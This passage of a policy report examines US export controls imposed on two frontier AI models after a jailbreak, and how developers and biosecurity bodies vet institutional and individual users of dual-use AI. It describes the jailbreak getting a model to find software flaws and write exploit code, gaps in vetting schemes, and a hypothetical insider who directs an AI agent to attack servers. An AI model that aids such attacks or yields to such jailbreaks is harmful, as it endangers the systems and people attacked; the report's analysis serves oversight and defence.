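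Prosecutors used the rules on arms exports, which are separate from the BIS regulations but also cover releases to foreigners inside the country. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011, holding that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data were on the official list of controlled arms. The warning therefore helped to convict him, and prosecutors did not charge the university. An institution can protect itself by warning its staff without protecting the technology. In this case, the warning came after a student had already seen restricted data, and it did not stop Roth from boarding the plane.

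### Approving a customer in advance

Since 2007 BIS has also offered *Validated End-User* status to companies abroad. An approved company can receive specified items at named sites without a separate licence for each shipment. The scheme began with China and soon extended to India. A committee of several US departments considers whether a company has a civilian record, can comply with the rules and will let US officials visit. The committee does not vet the company's engineers, so the scheme is almost purely institutional licensing.

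Validated end-user status has proved less secure than its name suggests. In 2023 BIS used it to let Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean chip-makers, bring American equipment into their Chinese factories indefinitely. In August 2025 BIS announced that these approvals would end that December, and it later issued annual licences for 2026. The companies now had to qualify every year because the US government had changed its policy on China.

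In 2024, BIS created a version of its advance-approval scheme for foreign data centres that wanted advanced AI chips. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 updated that version and introduced controls on *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would replace the rule. By June 2026, therefore, BIS had an established way to approve institutions in advance to receive chips, but none for access to AI models.

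### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a *jailbreak*, a prompting technique that gets past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

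Accounts of the next few days differ. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, for the administration's version, in which officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and it refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat.

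Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic, until further notice, to obtain an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026). This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The order was an *is-informed letter*, which BIS can use to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. BIS had often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that this one was unprecedented in its breadth.

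Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal authorities Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Lutnick's stated reason came from the second provision. He wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

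Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to throw out the order.

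On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees or its own foreign staff. Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that he had found appropriate safeguards in place. He reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the controls on Fable 5 unchanged. Anthropic described the approved group as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

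A third letter, dated 30 June, removed the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable became available again worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Bove (2026) reports.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company made several commitments to the government as well:

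- earlier access for designated agencies to test powerful models and their safeguards before release
- prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint security research
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores higher if it adds more to what attackers can already do, works for more kinds of attack, takes less effort to use or is easier to find. Such a scale might have shortened the dispute in June, since the two sides disagreed mainly about how much the technique added to attackers' abilities.

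### From nationality to a list of institutions

The table shows who Anthropic needed a licence to serve under the letters of 12 and 26 June.

| User | Licence needed from 12 June | Licence needed for Mythos 5 from 26 June |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No | No |
| Indian citizen on a work visa, at a listed power company | Yes | No |
| Indian citizen on a work visa, at an unlisted power company | Yes | Yes |
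| Indian citizen on a work visa, at Anthropic | Yes | No |
| Canadian freelancer in Toronto | Yes | Yes |

Two Indian analysts with the same skills and visa could therefore get different answers because of their employers. Officials probably knew no more about either woman on 26 June than they had two weeks earlier, but they had decided to rely on the power company that employed one of them. In the wording Axios quotes, the exemption depended on employment, not on any check of the individual.

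The rule of 12 June was very hard to apply user by user because developers don't normally collect the facts it depended on. An IP address suggests where someone is, but not their citizenship. A foreign passport shows citizenship, but the rule did not cover permanent residents of the United States, so Anthropic would have needed immigration documents as well. Even a nationality check that was right 99.9% of the time would have misclassified 200,000 people if 200 million had taken it.

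A developer may also be unable to tell who is using a business account. It may see that a request came from a law firm without knowing which employee typed it, and if the firm has built Claude into its own product, the request may come from the firm's customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to evaluate users' nationality.

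Ordinary deemed-export rules work because the government can rely on employers to check their engineers. An employer has already seen a foreign engineer's passport and visa, knows which project she is on, and usually has weeks to apply for a licence. Anthropic had the same information about its own staff but not about Fable's users, and the order took effect immediately. With more time, Anthropic could perhaps have kept Mythos running at its Glasswing partners by asking each one to limit use to US citizens and permanent residents.

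The list of 26 June required much less information. Anthropic only had to turn on the accounts of named organisations. It had presumably dealt with most or all of them already, since it had released Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners. Because foreign employees were exempt, nobody had to check the nationality of a power company's analysts.

The annex was in effect a small Validated End-User scheme, set up in two weeks. Unlike the Validated End-User scheme, it had no published criteria that an unlisted organisation could try to meet. Being left off the annex could also hurt people the order had never covered. An American analyst at an unlisted Glasswing partner needed no licence but still lacked access, because Anthropic at first restored Mythos only for the approved organisations.

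A list of approved users was unlikely to bring back Fable, which anyone with an account could use. The government ended up accepting a better classifier for that model, which treats users the same regardless of nationality, and did not rely on vetting. Its influence over Mythos continued after the licence requirement ended. On 30 June, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials to expand access to the remaining domestic and international partners.

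On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its next models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, identifies the release as GPT-5.6. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, had already provided for developers and officials to choose such "trusted partners" together.

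### Arguments over the order

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the case for the government (Loveless, 2026). Export controls have long covered software and know-how, and a model like Fable is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners a means of attack, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical argument afterwards. Sacks described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call.

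The argument for speed is reasonable, because a mistaken suspension would deprive users of Fable for a few weeks, while a successful attack on a power grid could do far more harm. But that argument supports suspending Fable for everybody and gives little support to a rule about foreigners, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. Officials may have wanted a complete shutdown and used export law because it was the quickest tool they had. Just Security argues that without broader safety rules for AI, Commerce may have no option but to issue private orders to single companies.

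Anthropic disputed the danger. In its tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders could check it because most of the models were public. If the result is right, the suspension hindered attackers almost not at all. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, rightly argued that it hindered defenders.

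Other critics objected to the process. A commentary in War on the Rocks argued that officials need a structured way to test even sound evidence and choose a proportionate response. Kessler confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said none was required. The choice of company also raised suspicion that officials wanted to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. This does not prove a punitive motive, but a published standard would have made the suspicion easier to dismiss.

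The order's scope is the hardest part to defend. Its stated concern was military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet it covered a nurse in Canada and Anthropic's own engineers. Rozenshtein warned that controls on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. The controls would not have stopped a foreign agent who hired an American stand-in. Allies also noticed the order's breadth. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

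### Is access to a model an export?

Fable's users receive the model's answers but not its weights. The order was lawful on its own terms only if export law covered the model and letting a foreigner use it counted as exporting it. Lawyers dispute both points.

The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick's letter did not identify one. Rozenshtein argues that the weights are the easiest part of a model to bring under the law, but a control on weights would apply only to the employees who handle them. He also considers whether an individual answer could count as technology, for example if it contained information needed for a controlled hacking tool. That theory fits the danger better, since the user does receive the answer. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, including their harmless answers.

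It is even less clear that access counts as a release. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no code or controlled technology. In 2016 it added that merely being able to access technology is not a release.

The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by *distillation*, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to working out a program's source code from its runnable version. Such reverse engineering is also possible but laborious, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version as a deemed export. The comparison is fair for ordinary software, but distillation may be a more practical way to copy a model than reverse engineering is to copy a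 large program.

The procedure is also in dispute. In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler's answer was that "is-informed" letters don't need the usual review. That describes how BIS handles such letters, but it doesn't obviously settle what the act requires when BIS relies on the act's section on emerging technology.

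Congress may resolve the question of access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, 2026), and the bill was still pending at the end of June. It would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. That inference seems fair, though legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt. Even under the bill, BIS could regulate remote access to a model only if the model were an item that export law covers.

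The courts have not answered either question. Legion dropped its case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). BIS could therefore try the same theory on another developer, which would have to comply before disputing it. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the route in the June executive order.

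In November BIS issued a rule on remote access to chips, but not to models. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also abolished the export category for model weights. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the old exemption for cloud services without entirely overturning it.

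The rule's test is where the customer's company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, not the nationality of each person who logs in. A data centre can usually find out where the headquarters is before it signs a contract. This test would miss an American company that secretly worked for a foreign government, but so would a nationality check on that company's American staff.

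## Vetting both: institutions with named users

A check on a company and a check on its employee can find different things, as the rules on security clearances illustrate. How much an AI developer gains from doing both depends largely on who carries out each check, because two checks that rely on the same company's assurances will tend to fail together.

### Four forms of joint vetting

Schemes that vet both parties combine the checks in different ways:

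1. Separate approval. The institution and the person must each pass, as with security clearances and select agents.
2. Named users. The institution passes and then tells the developer who will use the model. The developer may check those people itself, or just hold the institution to the list.
3. Sponsorship. An approved institution vouches for an outsider, such as a visiting scholar or a freelance tester.
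4. Split tiers. Individuals can get the lower tiers on their own, while only institutions can get the higher ones.

Split tiers are joint vetting only in a loose sense, because nobody has to pass both checks. OpenAI's Daybreak uses split tiers, and individuals are eligible for Blue but not Red. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program combines split tiers with a version of named users.

### Anthropic's three tiers

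Before October 2026 the programme had one level of access, which relaxed the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. The three current tiers all include Mythos but differ in what the models will help with. One tier is named after the *red team*, a group that looks for weaknesses in an organisation's systems by attacking them with permission.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
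|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits, imitating known attackers | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations; an individual's approval covers only herself | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
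| Target for review | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Approval changes only the cyber safeguards, so a red-team member who asks about virology faces the same restrictions as the public.

The review times are targets, and Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand. An organisation that applies for a higher tier but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while it waits. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, which helps honest firms that forgot a document but also dishonest firms that have learned which document to forge.

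Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application in depth with the US government. The applicant must show that it is authorised to test such systems and list the tasks it can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify. But according to Anthropic, existing members of Project Glasswing move into this tier without needing new approval for current models. A power company that joined Glasswing in June could hold access that a similar company applying in December would have to justify task by task.

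### Evidence for each kind of applicant

To get Defense Access, an organisation verifies its identity, describes its security work, accepts the terms and attests to a few basic controls. The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on who is applying.

A company with its own red team must prove that it has a security programme, for example with a current certificate from a recognised security audit or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. It must also show that its team is skilled, through a team member's professional certificate, published work or a redacted test report.

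A security firm needs only one credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A small firm with no such credential must have been registered for at least a year, advertise its services publicly, employ at least two certified testers and document a job from the past 12 months.

An accreditation is much stronger evidence than a CVE credit, because it usually means somebody has examined the firm, while a CVE credit may mean only that the firm found one flaw. A one-person company with a recent CVE credit has the listed evidence for Red Team Access, even though its owner could not apply for that tier as an individual. Anthropic can still refuse the company. The rule requiring two testers seems better designed, because it ensures somebody else at the firm understands the work.

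### Facts that Anthropic checks and facts it takes on trust

Anthropic prefers evidence that it can confirm at the source, such as a public registry or a certificate issuer's own page. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that someone applying on behalf of an organisation must show a photo ID, just as an individual applicant must. Persona, an outside identity-checking company, collects and holds the images. This process gives Anthropic one verified person per organisation, who may be an administrator who does no testing.

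| Fact | Anthropic's basis for believing it |
|---|---|
| The organisation exists | Legal name, address and registration number |
| The applicant is who she says she is | Photo ID and possibly a selfie |
| The firm has the credentials it lists | Registries, issuers' pages or full dated documents |
| The number of users is within the limit | Anthropic's own software counts them |
| Staff have passed background checks | The organisation attests to it |
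| Staff use devices that the organisation controls | The organisation attests to it |
| The organisation restricts outgoing network traffic | The organisation attests to it |
| Someone with authority approves each in-house test | The organisation confirms it |

Software can enforce some attestations, but no setting can confirm a background check. Organisations attest, for example, that they regularly replace their *API keys*, the long passwords that programs use to call a model. In the Claude Console, Anthropic's site for developers, a workspace with Red Team or Specialized Access stays inactive until the organisation has turned such keys off. From 15 December, Defense Access will also disallow long-lived keys and require a sign-in method that resists phishing.

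For most Red Team users, the only check on character is the attested background check, which their employer arranges. Anthropic has a decent reason not to ask for the results, since few people want a software supplier to hold their criminal record. It could still ask for proof that the checks took place. If ten of an organisation's 75 users had never been checked, asking for proof on ten users chosen at random would catch at least one of them about 78% of the time.

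### Who adds the users

Users are also named rather loosely. An in-house red team's application gives the team's name, its lead and its approximate headcount, so Anthropic need not receive a full list of members. An administrator can later add people without a new application if they belong to the team and meet the security requirements. But the organisation decides who belongs to the team, so it could move someone onto it and give them a seat the next day. The select-agent programme approves every worker by name, and its average registrant has 39 such workers, so checking 75 names would not be unreasonable.

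The administrator assigns the approval to particular workspaces or job roles. In the Console, every administrator takes up one of the 75 or 25 places, whether or not she uses the model. This resembles the select-agent rule, which treats anyone with a key to the freezer as having access. Counting administrators this way is sensible, but it does not vet them.

Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* says that if an organisation exceeds its limit, all its assigned workspaces lose access until the organisation is back within the limit. Adding a 76th person therefore cuts off access for the other 75 as well. The penalty is harsh but easy to reverse, and it gives administrators a reason to remove people who have left. A large company may still be able to exceed the limit overall, because it can have several Claude accounts, each with its own application.

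Defense Access is looser. Anthropic advises organisations to give it only to their security team and others who do security-related work. But on the Team plan, which is sold to smaller groups, approval automatically covers every user. If a firm of forty people has one security specialist and everyone is on the plan, all forty get fewer cyber blocks.

### When two checks fail together

A second check helps only to the extent that it catches people the first one missed. For example, if the check on institutions misses 20% of bad applicants, the check on persons misses 30%, and the errors are independent, then 6% get past both (0.20 × 0.30). If the errors aren't independent, the share could be as high as 20%, because everyone who gets past the institutional check might also get past the personal one. It could also be below 6% if each check tended to catch the people the other missed.

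Honest applicants must also pass both checks. If 90% of them pass the institutional check, 95% pass the personal one, and the errors are independent, about 86% pass both (0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%). The table applies these rates to the imaginary programme used earlier for individual vetting, with 20,000 applicants of whom 20 are malicious.

| Check (illustrative) | Malicious applicants admitted | Honest applicants rejected |
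|---|---|---|
| Institution only | 4 | 1,998 |
| Person only | 6 | 999 |
| Both, with independent errors | 1.2 on average | 2,897 |
| Both, with errors that overlap completely | 4 | 1,998 |

When the errors overlap completely, the personal check wastes money, because the results are the same as with the institutional check alone. The outcome is worse if the malicious applicants who fool one check always fool the other, but the two checks reject different honest people. The programme then admits the same 4 malicious applicants but rejects 2,997 honest ones, 999 more than the institutional check alone would.

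The two checks' failures are likely to overlap when the institution supplies the evidence for both. Anyone willing to set up a front company will presumably also attest falsely that it has checked its staff's backgrounds. A dishonest employee at an honest firm is a different problem, because the firm deserves to pass the institutional check. Only the personal check can stop her, so its 30% error rate matters far more than the combined 6%.

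Clearances and select-agent rules come closer to independence because the government checks workers against records that their employers don't control. Anthropic could move in that direction by verifying every Red Team user's ID. This would confirm who the users were but reveal little about their character, and a front company could still recruit a real person with a clean record. Anthropic could also choose and pay an outside screening company. At the $100 per person assumed earlier for a university, screening 75 users would cost $7,500, which seems modest for access to a model that writes exploits.

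### Results without the model

A fifth arrangement avoids most of this vetting. The developer approves a company that operates the model, and that company's customers receive only the results. A small clinic with no security staff could get a list of its weak points and patches for them without anyone there prompting Mythos.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes direct access as the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm. Someone who can receive only a patch or a security alert has much less room to do so. In August Anthropic therefore let customers on its Enterprise plan use Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's own code. For each flaw it finds, the tool gives severity and confidence ratings and suggests a fix, which a person must approve.

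The Cyber Verification Program has separate rules for companies that want to serve clients in this way. Ordinary approval doesn't cover client work, so a company must apply separately for each service or product and name a security contact and a company officer who signs off. Anthropic sorts them into three types:

- In a *managed service*, the company's own staff use the model on systems that the customer owns or operates. They review the work before delivering it, and the customer never sees the model's raw output. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week.
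- In a *constrained product*, customers use software built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic was not yet reviewing these applications in October. By December it was accepting them for Defense Access, on condition that the company lets Anthropic retain data.
- An *unconstrained product* would let customers prompt the model themselves. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for these.

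A company that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement clients, because someone is more likely to pass on or repurpose the capability. It also considers whether anyone could compel an organisation to give up its access. These considerations partly address the earlier problem of the reputable firm with military clients, though Anthropic doesn't specify in its description when it would refuse access.

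Results can still be dangerous, because a list of unpatched flaws is as useful to an attacker as to the owner, and even a patch shows where the flaw was. Claude Security is meant for code that the customer owns, but anybody can copy an open-source project and submit it for scanning. Limiting customers to results therefore does more to keep them from writing exploits than from finding flaws. It also doesn't suit researchers, who often need to follow a hunch through dozens of prompts. But for organisations that just want their systems fixed, it seems safer than giving them seats, and the developer doesn't have to vet people who have no security training.

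### How DNA-synthesis firms screen their customers

Biologists order custom DNA from companies that synthesise it. These companies face much the same choice as AI developers, and their answer has influenced most proposals for vetting users of biological AI. *Customer screening* is their term for checking who is buying and why.

*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* describes the usual screening process. A company makes basic checks when a customer opens an account. It then compares each order with a database of *sequences of concern*, meaning sequences that could help someone build a dangerous biological agent. If an order matches, the company investigates the user and the intended use before shipping anything. According to the Center for Health Security, the American guidance says the company must establish that both the individual customer and the institution are legitimate.

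*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of guidance issued in 2024 by the US and UK governments, an industry consortium and the standards body ISO. All four call for checking every customer's identity. For orders containing sequences of concern, they also call for checks on the customer's institution and the intended use. They differ more on vetting the individual, and only the UK and industry documents mention government-issued ID for these orders.

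The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, has turned this guidance into forms. If a customer orders a sequence of concern, a biosafety officer at the customer's institution can sign to confirm that the institution has approved the work, so the DNA company doesn't have to judge the project itself. An early draft required this signature from every established institution. IBBIS changed it after hearing that some highly reputable laboratories, including some funded by the Institut Pasteur, have no formal approval process. Customers at such institutions can now offer other evidence, such as proof that the institution is an established legal entity and provides biosafety training. AI developers who plan to rely on biosafety committees would run into the same problem.

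The screening has several weak points. Customers asked to explain their purpose often write just "research purposes", according to Carter and colleagues. Some genuine researchers in sub-Saharan Africa use personal email addresses, so they fail a check for an institutional address. An approval doesn't list everyone who may work on the project. Resellers cause the most trouble, since the company that makes the DNA relies on them to identify themselves as resellers and may never learn who receives it. An AI developer that lets partners build products on its model takes on a similar risk.

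American policy is also unsettled. The 2024 framework required recipients of federal research funding to buy DNA from screened suppliers, but a May 2025 executive order directed agencies to revise or replace it. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* still lists the new version as pending. A bill summarised by the advocacy group ARI (2026) would go further by requiring all sellers of synthetic DNA, and of the machines that make it, to verify customers' identity and legitimacy.

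The main thing AI developers can learn from DNA companies is when to ask questions. A DNA company asks most customers for very little and saves the hard questions for the few orders that need them. An AI developer usually asks its questions once, at the application, and then allows thousands of requests. It could ask for a project description or a colleague's confirmation when a biologist first requests something sensitive. A two-day wait would irritate the biologist, who is already used to waiting for DNA, but it would be too long for a security analyst in the middle of an attack. Cost may be less of an obstacle than it was. Carter and colleagues cite research in which AI models with access to publication records and sanctions lists matched human experts at verifying customers, for about a tenth of the cost.

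### The NTI framework

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) adapts customer screening to software that predicts or designs biological molecules. Carter and Butchello wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, after interviewing developers, funders and biosecurity experts. The framework sorts tools into four levels of risk. The checks depend on the tool's level and on whether the user downloads the model or uses it on the developer's servers.

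| Risk level and example | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low: predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low: a general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium: designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
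| 4, high: trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

A tool moves to a higher level if it was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms. Generality matters for models like Mythos. A narrow tool for the gene-therapy virus is level 3, but a model that can do the same work without specialised training, along with many other tasks, might belong higher.

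The required proof of legitimacy also increases in steps, starting with a light check on both the person and the institution and becoming stricter for each. To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a plausible link to an institution or relevant group. To show a reason for access, she might have a video call or present a government ID, and point to publications or conference talks. For a specific project, the developer checks documents such as a grant and may contact a colleague who knows the plans. Carter and Butchello offer these as examples and allow for a reasonable explanation from someone who lacks the usual credentials.

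Carter and Butchello explicitly base their checks on DNA synthesis screening. The affiliation check resembles what DNA companies ask of customers who order harmless sequences, and the stricter checks resemble those for sequences of concern. DNA companies often also ask for a biosafety officer's signature. Carter and Butchello ask for less because software alone doesn't give anyone a physical pathogen.

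Carter and Butchello relax the checks for hosted tools because, as Shevlane also argued, a host keeps control of the model and can monitor its use. The argument is sound if the host does monitor use. But they concede that many monitoring methods are underdeveloped, so a host could relax its checks today while relying on monitoring that doesn't yet work. OpenAI's conditions for GPT-Rosalind are considerably stricter than the framework's, even though OpenAI also hosts its models.

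The framework also allows for sponsorship. A funder or research network that hosts tools for its members could treat membership or a member's endorsement as evidence of legitimacy. Such a network may know a small laboratory in Nairobi much better than an American developer would. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is planning something similar for an AI platform that would speed up vaccine development. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, say that users will face stricter verification for riskier capabilities, and that those who need the full range will sign legal agreements.

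Academic developers may have little reason to adopt any of it. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), whose author sits on promotion committees at the University of Virginia, points out that such committees reward openly released code and models and would mostly give no credit for a restricted release. The developer would also have to pay for hosting.

For general-purpose models, *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends sorting answers rather than tools into three categories. Models would withhold the most dangerous material from practically everyone, give a second category only to verified scientists with institutional oversight, and answer everything else freely. The paper notes that nobody has yet systematically deployed such verification for AI. OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology programmes are a start, but each covers only that company's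 models.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Vetting can also start earlier, with the data used to train a model. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five *Biosecurity Data Levels* for newly created data on pathogens. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers general data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and would require managed access with logs of who used it. Level 2 covers data on traits such as a virus's ability to jump between species, and would add accreditation of each user's identity. Level 3 covers data on how human viruses spread, cause disease and evade immunity, and its use would also need approval. Level 4 covers data on variants worse than those found in nature, and users would be screened in advance.

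The case for controlling data rests on early experiments. Developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. When researchers later trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. This result also shows that anyone who obtains the data can undo the omission. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their levels assume that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are especially important. If models can learn as much from genetic sequences alone, the levels would need revision.

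At the upper levels, researchers would work in a *trusted research environment*, a type of secure computer system already used for medical records. They run their code on the data inside the system, and only outputs that have passed a check can leave. The system's operators separately approve researchers and their institutions, and the institutions sign an agreement limiting the work to projects in the public interest.

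The proposal borrows less from DNA synthesis than the NTI framework does. Its clearest borrowing is automatic risk scoring, in which software flags suspicious jobs for human review, much as DNA companies flag suspicious orders. Most of the rest comes from rules on medical privacy and research safety.

Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that institutions can police themselves, because they think existing rules give too much authority to people who aren't objective about the research they oversee. They want an independent national board to write the rules. Yet under their plan, the lead scientist would classify her own data first, an institutional or regional committee would usually review her decision, and the board would handle only the more worrying experiments. This division of work is probably unavoidable given the number of laboratories, but much would still depend on the institution's judgement.

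Access controls could also slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions for any pathogen that causes a significant outbreak. But officials must first recognise that an outbreak is significant, and in the weeks before they do, the scientists best placed to tell them may be waiting for access to the data.

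## Who answers for misuse by a vetted user

Some of the people a developer approves will misuse their access, however carefully it screens them. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the company doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse. Developers therefore also rely on deterrence, which works only if someone can find, question and penalize the culprit.

### Three parts of accountability

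Accountability has three parts, and a scheme can supply one without the others:

- Being identifiable. Someone can connect the act to the person who did it.
- Having to explain. Someone with authority can demand her reasons, and she has to answer.
- Bearing a penalty. She loses something, such as money, a job, access or her freedom.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes accountability as a relationship in which someone must justify their conduct to a body that can question them and pass judgement, and may face consequences. Nobody can question a person they haven't found, so identification has to come first. But verifying a user's name achieves little if the user answers to nobody, and a company can pay a fine without ever explaining what happened.

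### An attack from the hospital's account

Suppose one of the hospital's six analysts has a grudge against a medical-billing company that once fired her. She uses the hospital's approved account to start an *AI agent*, a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs. She tells it that the hospital owns the billing company's servers and asks it to test them. The agent finds a flaw and writes an exploit that takes the servers down for a week. Clinics across the country can't send bills, and the losses reach $100 million.

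The developer approved the hospital, the hospital accepted the terms, an administrator assigned the seat, the analyst gave the instruction, and the agent carried it out. The table shows where accountability is likely to fail at each step. Under individual vetting, the analyst would have used her own approval.

| | Individual vetting | Institutional licensing | Joint vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Explains itself only if a court or official asks | The same | The same |
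| Hospital | Never agreed to explain or pay | Must explain and pay, but may be too important to cut off | The same as under institutional licensing |
| Administrator | Has no role | Explains herself to the hospital, and rarely faces a penalty | The same, though the developer may know her name |
| Analyst | Identifiable if she is the account holder, but has no supervisor and can't pay | The developer may not know which analyst it was, and she can't pay | Identifiable to the hospital and the developer, but still can't pay |
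| Agent | Leaves a record, but nobody can penalise it | The same | The same |

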